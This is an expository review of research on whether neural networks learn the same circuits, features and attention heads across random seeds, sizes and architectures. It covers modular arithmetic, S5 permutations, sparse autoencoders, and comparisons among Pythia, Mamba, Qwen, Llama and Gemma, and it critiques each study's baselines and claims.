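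Suppose the network has to determine whether two shuffles in a row move an object from place 1 to place 5. They do if the first shuffle puts the object in the place from which the second moves an object to place 5. A neuron can compare these two places by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting one place's value from the other's. The result is zero only if the places match. The activation function turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron has to subtract in the opposite order to detect those mismatches. If either neuron is active, the combined shuffle doesn't move the object from place 1 to place 5. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending places, and together they identify the combined shuffle.

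Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the shuffles of six objects. For more than 99% of the neurons, grouping the inputs by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation in activity, usually to almost nothing. They also replaced the activation function with one that turns negative totals positive. If the networks check whether a total is zero, this should lower the loss, because one neuron can then do what otherwise takes two. Average loss on S5 fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix account doesn't predict.

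The two teams agree that the logits correlate with the traces of certain representations. Stander and colleagues showed that an algorithm based on cosets would produce the same correlation, because the number of cosets that c shares with the right answer also rises and falls with the trace. The teams disagree about the hidden layer. Chughtai and colleagues reported extracting the product matrices from it almost exactly, while Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional sign representation. Since the architecture and the task were the same, the teams disagree about what the networks do.

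Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Neurons compare pairs of these vectors. The network therefore does use representations, as Chughtai and colleagues said, but it doesn't need general matrix multiplication to do so.

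Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation more strictly by turning it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input pair. For 45% of their S5 networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than checking every pair. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation is either incomplete or not precise enough for a tight guarantee.

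### The claim of one abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clocks, Pizzas and cosets are versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder selects a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets.

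The theorem depends on factoring p, but the networks' method also works when p is prime. In the table for p = 7, the answers with positive logits are 0, 1 and 2 for frequency k = 1, then 1, 4 and 5 for k = 2, and 1, 3 and 6 for k = 3. Only 1 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets because their members are neighbours on the circle for that frequency but not exactly equivalent. In their abstract algorithm, a network picks a few frequencies, finds the approximate coset that contains the answer for each one, and combines the results.

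They tested this on MLP networks and on both of Zhong and colleagues' transformer designs, with one to four layers. Most neurons in the first layer closely followed the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b. Replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved the networks' accuracy in many of the settings tested, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicted, except in one-layer MLP networks without trainable embeddings, which used every available frequency. They do not know why adding a layer or trainable embeddings changes this.

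The claim is testable, because neurons that didn't follow waves, or a number of frequencies that grew in proportion to p in deeper networks, would have counted against it. But it describes the networks more abstractly than the accounts it aims to unify. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. On that view, Clock and Pizza could each correctly describe a different implementation. The claim doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses, so it supports weak universality but not the strong version. For groups in general, it is a conjecture. The researchers' own experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' work for shuffles.

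In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and plotted the signals entering each group for every pair of inputs. The Clock should have produced a circle and the Pizza a filled disc, but both networks produced almost the same disc. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and found that neurons in both kinds of transformer usually responded most strongly when a and b were close together, supposedly a mark of the Pizza.

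Their own measurements still show some difference between the two transformer designs. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the designs were 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance and 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity. The researchers call the second gap a "very strong difference". Individual networks of the two designs overlap on both measures, so neither measure can reliably classify a single network. In the transformer with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also respond to a + b directly, which suggests that attention does some of the multiplication that the Clock requires. The evidence fits a difference of degree better than two separate algorithms.

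The fourth design, an MLP network that receives the two embeddings side by side, produced a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same solution because flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc. Nobody disputes the shapes, so whether the networks match depends on how much detail the comparison keeps.

### From toy tasks to language models

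Marchetti and colleagues cite several studies that found similar wave-like features in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. But unlike most tasks language models do, arithmetic has an exact mathematical structure. The method Jeong and colleagues used to predict the solution a network will reach requires such structure. No theorem lists the possible ways to summarise a report or judge whether an argument is sound, so weak universality is much harder to test on these tasks.

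The amount of variation does not carry over to language models either. Networks trained on toy tasks may vary more than language models do, since modular addition with a prime modulus offers many equally good frequencies and language has no such exact symmetry. They may also vary less, because a large model has room for many more procedures and can run several at once.

An S5 network has only 14,400 possible inputs, and both teams could examine all of them along with every weight. They still gave conflicting accounts of the hidden layer, because the same correlations fitted both. Progress required further experiments and then an explanation precise enough to prove something about accuracy. Researchers who study a language model see a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so a plausible account of one of its circuits deserves less confidence than either account of S5 did.

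Networks that share an algorithm can also make different mistakes. If noise disturbed the logits in the example with p = 7, a network using k = 1 would be most likely to answer 0 or 2, while one using k = 2 would be most likely to answer 4 or 5. A network using the Pizza algorithm would be most prone to error on pairs such as 2 + 6. Knowing that all these networks add numbers on a circle is enough to predict their answers when they work, but predicting how each one fails also requires knowing its frequencies and how it combines them.

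## The same model trained from different random starts

Researchers don't have a list of possible solutions for language models like the one they had for toy networks, so they have to compare the parts of models from different training runs directly. Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 small transformers and compared their attention heads this way.

### How the study scored a head

The transformers came in 26 configurations. Twenty-four cover every combination of two, four or eight layers; 8 or 16 heads per layer; MLP blocks or none; and Adam or AdamW as the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The other two use GPT-2-small's design, one with each optimizer. The researchers trained 50 models of each smaller configuration on 2 billion tokens of text, and five of each GPT-2-small configuration on 9 billion. Models with the same configuration differed only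 in their random seed.

Because a head's number means nothing across refits, the researchers looked for each head's closest counterpart. They compared heads by their attention matrices. For a given prompt, this matrix has one row per token, which gives the share of attention that the head pays to that token and to each earlier one. All refits of a configuration split text into the same tokens, so their matrices line up entry by entry. The stability score of a head in one refit, the anchor, takes four steps:

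1. For one prompt, write out the head's matrix and that of a candidate head in another refit as two long lists of numbers. Their cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. Attention is never negative, so the result lies between 0 and 1.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in the same layer of the other refit, and keep the highest average.
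4. Repeat for all the other refits, and average the best matches.

In symbols, if A(p) is a head's matrix on prompt p:

stability of head h = average over refits of [ max over heads j in the same layer of ( average over prompts of cos(Aₕ(p), Aⱼ(p)) ) ]

Suppose a layer has three heads and the anchor is compared with two other refits. One anchor head's average similarities to the three heads are 0.62, 0.91 and 0.70 in the first refit and 0.55, 0.66 and 0.73 in the second. Its best matches are 0.91 and 0.73, so its stability is (0.91 + 0.73)/2 = 0.82. Two anchor heads can have the same best match, so high scores throughout a layer don't guarantee that its heads match one to one with those in another refit.

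### The dip in the middle layers

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In most of the deeper models, heads were also more stable near the input and output than in between. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer models was between 40% and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened as models got deeper.

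When Bali and colleagues let a head match any head in any layer, the scores rose slightly, as they expected from a larger pool of candidates. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer. Heads in the middle layers had their best matches in neighbouring layers more often than other heads did.

The researchers also cut 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This correlation was negative in 25 of the 26 configurations, but its strength varied a lot, from −0.84 to −0.03 among the eight-layer models alone. It is uninformative for a two-layer model, because a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1.

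This pattern led them to try weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. They used it in their AdamW runs but not in their Adam runs. With AdamW, heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all the models without them. The shallower models with MLP blocks gained little. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed. So two training recipes can produce models that predict text about equally well but differ in how reliably their heads reappear across random starts.

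For GPT-2-small, the AdamW runs also used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs (0.0001 against 0.00005, according to the appendix), so the gain might come partly from larger training steps. In the smaller models, only weight decay changed.

The researchers compared the residual stream across refits using CKA and found it more similar than the heads that write to it. They suggest this could explain how models with different heads arrive at similar predictions. They also measured the importance of each head in the anchor by zeroing it and recording how much perplexity rose. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the head's stability. The correlations tended to fall with depth, so that in later layers the less stable heads tended to be more important.

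Bali and colleagues call these per-layer correlations small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation, positive or negative, has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 12 heads, about 0.58. In the abstract, they say that unstable heads in deeper layers are more important than their peers, but in the lay summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they limit this to "some deeper layers". In the conclusion, they go further and suggest that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to replicate. But the correlations only rank heads against others in the same layer, so they can't identify the most critical components of the model.

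### High scores from a shared habit

Many attention heads spend most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2-XL and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B had a sink.

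An attention head usually writes very little from the first token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared what each head in one GPT-2-medium model would write from the first token with what it would write from others. For the median head, the first token's contribution was 19.4 times smaller than the average. The paper suggests that attending to the first token turns the head off. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also treats such heads as possibly inactive.

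A shared habit of this kind can make two different heads look nearly identical. Here are the attention matrices of two invented heads on a three-token prompt:

| Attention from | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Token 3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0.1 |

The products of matching entries add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0 = 2.63. Each list has a squared length of 2.64, so the cosine similarity is 2.63/2.64, or about 0.996. But at token 3, head A takes its information from the previous token and head B takes it from the current one. If the first token contributes almost nothing, the heads write entirely different things at token 3. Leaving out the attention paid to the first token would lower the cosine similarity to 0.5.

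Heads in the AdamW runs may look more alike partly because more of them have attention sinks on the first token. When Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters, 15.2% of heads had a sink without weight decay and 18.2% had one with a decay of 0.1, the value Bali and colleagues used. Smaller learning rates made sinks less common. The increase of three percentage points with weight decay seems too small to explain the whole gain in stability, but the two teams trained different models. Recalculating stability without the first column of each attention matrix would show how much of the gain remains.

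### What score would chance produce?

A stability of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated heads would score. The study's appendices contain no such baseline, for example scores for untrained heads or for heads with their attention shuffled.

The baseline certainly isn't zero. The first row of every attention matrix is a single 1, because the first token can attend only to itself, and the next few rows offer little choice. Suppose two heads have nothing in common and each puts all its attention, row by row, on one randomly chosen token. In row i they agree with probability 1/i, so for a prompt of n tokens their expected similarity is:

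(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) / n

This chance score is 0.46 for 5 tokens and 0.09 for 50. Some of the fall in stability on longer prompts could therefore come from the measure itself, although attention in real heads isn't random. Gu and colleagues also found that fewer heads pass their threshold for an attention sink on longer texts, which would remove another source of agreement. Taking the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the chance score further, especially for layers with more heads.

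Bali and colleagues measure what they call commonness, the average similarity between a head and the other heads in its own layer of the same model. This is the closest thing to a baseline in the study. Commonness follows nearly the same curve as stability, high in the early and late layers and low in the middle. They present this as a second finding, that middle-layer heads are the most distinctive, but it also changes the meaning of the stability finding, because if all the heads in a layer look alike, each will have a good match in any refit.

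In an invented example, one head has a stability of 0.95 in a layer whose heads resemble each other at 0.93, and another has a stability of 0.70 in a layer whose heads resemble each other at 0.30. The first head scores higher, but its match is barely closer than any of its neighbours would be, while the second head's match is much closer than its neighbours. Measured against their neighbours, heads in the middle layers might be easier to recognise across refits.

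The comparison with the residual stream has a similar problem. The researchers scored heads and streams with different measures, so 0.9 on one does not mean the same as 0.9 on the other. CKA, the measure for streams, can also be high by chance. The formula for random noise, d/(n + d), gives about 0.84 for two unrelated streams with 512 entries (d) if the researchers took one activation from each of their 100 prompts (n). They used a non-linear version of CKA, so the exact figure would differ, but much of the stream's high score may come from the measure itself.

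### From heads to circuits

Bali and colleagues conclude that the circuits of language models are less universal than the models' similar performance suggests, and they draw consequences for overseeing AI systems. But their evidence is about where individual heads attend, and they did not extract any circuits. Models whose heads attend to different places may still share a circuit, and similar attention doesn't guarantee that they do.

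Heads with matching attention patterns can belong to different circuits, because attention patterns don't show what a head writes or which earlier components supplied its input. Equivalent circuits can also contain heads that don't match well. With a different random start, a model might use two heads for a job that one head does in another model, or do that job a layer later. Those heads would then have no close counterpart in the same layer, even though the models take the same steps.

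The study's models also had at most 124 million parameters, and the results for the largest design come from only five refits per optimizer. Its conclusion goes further than its evidence, which shows only that in small transformers, attention patterns vary more between random starts in the middle layers than near the input, and that the optimizer affects how much they vary.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* comes closer to comparing circuits. The study searched each of ten training runs of Pythia-160M for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer to the task with Mary and John. A set passed if replacing its output at the last token with its output from another sentence made the model give that other sentence's answer on more than 90% of prompts. All ten runs did the task with 91% to 99% accuracy. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads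 in three runs. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest set the search found had five heads.

Counting heads exaggerates small differences, since a head that works on 91% of prompts passes and one that works on 89% fails. But the differences here are much larger. In one run, a single head was enough on 99.4% of prompts, while the best head in another run was enough on only 23.6%. Runs do not always differ this way, since the five models with GPT-2-small's design that each relied on one pair of heads were also trained with a single recipe from different random starts.

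The study also followed a single run of Pythia-160M through training. From step 20,000 to the end, the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set of heads grew from one to five. A difference of that size between two training runs might reflect when training stopped as well as the random start. Researchers who compare only the final checkpoints can't separate the two effects.

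The sets in this study contain only heads that act at the last token, so they cover only the end of a circuit. Researchers know more about the rest of the circuit for induction. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer model three times from the same random weights, changing only the embeddings, the output layer, the tokenizer and the order of the data. All three runs developed induction heads, in 12 places altogether, but no two runs had one in the same place. Arbitrary numbering of heads can't explain the different positions, because the heads had identical weights at the start. Trott found that previous-token heads similarly form at a consistent time but not in a consistent layer.

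The positions of induction heads became predictable once a model had learned the circuit. Fittschen and colleagues trained a model on English, gave it new embeddings and a new tokenizer, and trained it again from three seeds. The induction heads overlapped by 0.83 between pairs of these runs, and the heads common to all three were exactly those from the first round of training. The earlier training also gave the models a head start in learning English. They then wrote an induction circuit by hand into an otherwise random model, using a few measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. After 30 million words, this model did as well as those that had kept the trained weights.

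The induction mechanism can work in many places in a model, and random details of training determine which one the model uses. This fits weak universality better than the idea that each run finds a different solution. Induction is a favourable case for universality, though, because text is full of repetition and the circuit that exploits it is simple. The number of heads varies across the Pythia runs, and nobody has traced the full circuits to find out whether the runs use one procedure or several.

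### Universal neurons

Neurons are smaller units than heads, and very few of them recur across models trained from different random seeds. Gurnee and colleagues recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens in five GPT-2-medium models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

With 98,304 candidates per model, even a neuron with no true counterpart will correlate with some of them. The researchers therefore used a baseline, which the study of attention heads lacks. They mixed the neurons of each layer in random proportions, found each neuron's best correlation with these mixtures, and subtracted it from the neuron's best correlation with a real candidate. They counted a neuron as universal if the remaining correlation averaged more than 0.5. By this measure, 1,253 neurons were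 universal, about 1.3%, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.5. They chose models with the same design and data because these seemed most likely to match, so they expect even less agreement when more than the seed changes. The low figure may understate how much the models have in common, because a search for matching pairs of neurons will miss a concept that two models represent with different combinations of neurons.

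Most of the universal neurons were easy to describe. For 18 letters of the alphabet, the researchers found neurons that respond to the letter itself and, less strongly, to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to whatever follows a comma, to plurals, or to places in Canada. A later study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that such neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them are still universal at the next stage of training. Removing them significantly increased the models' loss.

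The five models were much more alike in how their neurons' roles change from layer to layer. From about halfway through, more and more neurons raise the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years. Near the output, neurons that lower the logits of such a group outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this sequence in all five GPT-2-medium models, and largely the same one in five Pythia models of different sizes. A researcher who learned the sequence from one model could expect it in the next, but would have to look again for nearly every individual neuron. Even a neuron that people can describe accurately may exist in only one run, which limits how useful readable neurons can be.

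### When the tool has its own random start

Attention patterns and neuron activations come directly from the model, but the features of a sparse autoencoder come from a second network with its own training run. That run also starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. They then paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the direction they read from the activations and in the direction they write back. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35%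 of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

In larger autoencoders, with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of features were shared across seeds. Overlap fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total activation of its features, had more overlap across seeds than the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Features without a partner often had clear explanations, so a description that fits a feature well is no evidence that a second autoencoder would learn the same feature.

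In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Masking the stable features damaged the reconstruction of the activations much more than masking four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often, but they are not necessarily noise, since they tended to respond to surface details such as a particular fragment of a word.

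The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder. For example, in three dimensions, one autoencoder might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might use (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Either set can describe every point in the space. But the highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is 2/3, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two autoencoders have no features in common.

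On average, a feature in this study reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. The figure for Pythia-160M was 42%, but the two are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues required a match only in the direction that a feature writes. Their autoencoders also had half as many features, which tends to increase overlap.

The stakes are easiest to understand in medicine, the field Bali and colleagues chose for their warning. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) used autoencoders to study a model of patient records with 14.5 million parameters. Only 21% of the features reappeared across three seeds. The paper therefore recommends treating individual features as statistical properties of what the model learned, not as robust biomarkers. This problem arises even when the clinical model stays the same, so retraining that model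 would not have revealed it.

To separate variation between refits from variation between autoencoders, researchers need to repeat the analysis on one model before they compare refits. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same model share 42% of their features, and autoencoders trained on two refits share 40%. Almost all of the disagreement would then come from the autoencoders. If the second figure were 10%, the refits would probably differ. Researchers can match features across refits by the text that activates them, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons. They can't match them by direction, because separately trained models have no common coordinates. They then have to use the same matching method within the single model, so that the two percentages are comparable.

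## Models of different sizes, architectures and developers

Two retrained copies of one model differ only in their random initialization. Models from different developers usually also differ in training data, tokenizer, architecture, size and optimizer, and one may have had extra training to follow instructions. Any of these differences, including the initialization, could explain why two models have different circuits. A match between such models is stronger evidence of universality than a match between retrained copies, because it occurs despite more differences.

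Different tokenizers also make it harder to compare models. Bali and colleagues' stability score compares attention matrices entry by entry, which is impossible if one model splits "1923" into four tokens and another into two. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement, therefore compares languages within each model and does not compare head positions across models.

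Outside researchers can run these experiments only on models whose developers publish the weights, such as Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The largest language model in this section has 32 billion parameters. Developers can study their own private models, but comparing the circuits of two companies' private models would require both companies to cooperate.

### One family at different sizes

Comparing model sizes within one family holds most other things constant. The Pythia models, for example, all learn from the same data. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were IOI (the task with Mary and John), subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and completing "The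 war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model and checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The same kinds of head formed at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which helps the model get from "11" to "12", lost that function just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance stayed about the same during these changes.

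Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had also changed by working out the IOI circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then measuring three of its steps at other checkpoints and in three larger models. Each step's score was the effect on the logit difference of ablating the heads thought to carry it out, divided by the effect of ablating every component that could have contributed. For example, if ablating the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and ablating everything that feeds the name movers lowers it by 2, the score is 75%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They did not shift sharply when heads swapped roles.

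This is good evidence that the steps persist, but a score just above 50% means that other components account for nearly half the effect. The scores also cover only the steps found in Pythia-160M, so they could miss an additional procedure in a larger model. The circuits differed in some details. Pythia-160M does not use duplicate token heads for IOI, while the larger models do. Heads that suppress repeated names help the Pythia models by lowering the logit of the wrong name, whereas similar heads in GPT-2-small lower the logit of the right name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, though these come from only five models.

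Someone who knows the IOI circuit in a small Pythia model can therefore expect the same main steps in a larger one, but has to find the heads again. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. They also can't tell whether the result holds outside Pythia.

### A model without attention

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two models with different architectures but the same training data and tokenizer. They were Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which has no attention heads. Mamba reads text from left to right, updating a running summary, called its state, at every token. Each layer also has a short convolution, which mixes a token's information with that of the three tokens before it.

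Since Mamba has no direct equivalent of a transformer's neurons, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and compared the features. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens. They repeated the search in a retrained copy of Pythia, and again in a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

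| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders on a refit | 0.76 |
| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the autoencoders accounts for most of the gap between the average and a perfect 1. Training the model from a new random start lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Few comparisons between models include both baselines, the retrained autoencoders and the new random start.

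The small gap slightly overstates Mamba's similarity to Pythia, because Mamba's 24 layers supplied twice as many candidate features as the refit's 12. The features that matched best were the simplest, such as those that respond to one punctuation mark or one word ending. Two models with the same tokenizer can easily both learn these. Features for more complex themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. However, simple features also raise the refit's score, so they don't explain why Mamba's score is so close to it. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth. For example, a feature from layer 5 of Pythia was most likely to match one around layer 10 of Mamba.

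Wang and colleagues then used path patching to look for an induction circuit in Mamba. In the sentence "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", a transformer's previous-token head records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". Mamba makes this connection one token later, at "ley", where the convolution in layer 17 combines "D" and "urs" and the layer stores the pair in its state. When "D" appears again, the model retrieves "urs". The researchers call the one-token delay the off-by-one motif. Mamba could in principle store the pair at "urs", and they do not know why it does not.

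Both models associate a token with the one before it, store the association and look it up later. At that level of description they use the same algorithm, though they share no components. But a researcher who looked for the stored pair at "urs", where a transformer puts it, would miss it in Mamba. Wang and colleagues judged the similarity of the circuits by inspection and acknowledge they did not measure it.

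### Attention heads that share keys and values

Many recent transformers save memory by using grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that grouped-query attention also concentrates circuits in fewer heads. The study compares three Pythia models, in which each head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many ablations it took to cause 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task.

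| Ablations needed | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Recalling facts | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so its figure for that task means little. The facts tested were ones that all three models in a family knew. The paper gives a figure of eight ablations for recall in Qwen2.5 0.5B, but its results table gives a different one.

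The counts for the two families are in different units. Venkatesh explains that ablating shared values disables every head that uses them. One ablation therefore removes six heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and seven in the other two Qwen models. Counted in heads, Qwen no longer has the lower count on IOI, with six or seven compared with two to five for Pythia. On induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5 1.5B could remove as many as 36 heads, compared with 22 in Pythia 1.4B. Only the difference on recall is clearly too large for the mismatch in units to explain.

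Even that difference may not come from a circuit for recalling facts. In the two larger Qwen models, the same group of first-layer heads matters most for both recall and IOI. Removing it probably damages most tasks, as removing GPT-2-small's first MLP block would. Venkatesh ablated random heads in the middle layers as a control, but that cannot rule out such general damage. Ablating other first-layer groups and testing unrelated tasks would show whether the damage is specific.

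Venkatesh also acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe. The title's claim about architecture therefore remains a hypothesis until someone isolates the effect of grouped-query attention by training matched models with and without it.

### Is 1923 greater than 1987?

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that circuits differ between developers. The researchers gave six models questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". All six models were right at least 98% of the time. The researchers then swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, and copied the output of one head at a time from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. A head's score is the share of the difference between the two runs that copying its output restores. Layers are numbered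 from 0.

| Model | Accuracy | Layer of top head | Top score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.8% | 17 of 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8% | 24 of 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.7% | 22 of 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% | 18 of 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 98.1% | 15 of 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 99.8% | 25 of 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

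In all four Qwen models, one or two heads stand out between 60% and 67% of the way through the model. The researchers traced the circuit further in Qwen2.5 3B, where a head in layer 20 feeds both of the important heads in layer 24. One of the layer 24 heads mainly drives a later neuron that favours "Yes", and the other mainly drives one that favours "No". Qwen3 1.7B has a similar arrangement.

Bhardia and colleagues also plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed before the layer with the important heads and separate after it, so those heads seem to create the signal. In Llama 3, the prompts had separated by layer 13, two layers before its top head. In Gemma 2, they began to separate around layer 18. The researchers conclude that Llama and Gemma produce the signal earlier and use more components to do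 so.

The head scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's top head scores 2.6 times as high as its second. In Qwen2.5 7B, the largest Qwen model, the ratio is 1.7, and the third and fourth heads score nearly as high as the second. By this measure, Llama's scores are more concentrated in its top head than Qwen's are. The difference in timing is also uncertain, because the plot shows only the two directions with the most variation. The signal might be present earlier in Qwen too, but weaker than other variation in the stream.

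The tokenizer may contribute as well. The two numbers begin six tokens apart in Qwen and Gemma but four apart in Llama, whose tokenizer can put three digits in one token. Processing "192" as one token might let Llama compare the numbers sooner, but that wouldn't explain Gemma's early signal.

Four of the six models are Qwen models, so the comparison between developers depends on one Llama and one Gemma model. These two are also the largest models and the only ones the paper labels as instruction-tuned. Size alone might explain some of the difference, since the largest Qwen model has the lowest top score in its family. Grouped-query attention cannot explain the difference, because all six models use it.

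Bhardia and colleagues did not trace circuits in Llama or Gemma, because they found no clear set of heads to start from. They accept that these models might contain a circuit that is spread out and hard to detect. The experiment therefore shows that a description of the Qwen circuit in terms of one or two heads does not apply to Gemma, but Gemma could still compare numbers by the same procedure.

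### Which heads matter for the same task

Xu (2026) makes the stronger claim in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* that even the type of head responsible for the task differs between models. Xu compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, both from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about a billion parameters per token. Xu selected heads by where they attend, ablated each type as a group, and measured the change in IOI accuracy.

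In Pythia, ablating the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. In OLMo, ablating them raised accuracy by 6 points, while ablating five S-inhibition heads lowered it by 32. In OLMoE, the name movers mattered most, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 18 points. Xu found similar differences between models on three other tasks. Across all 12 combinations of task and model, no two shared both the most important type of head and a similar effect size.

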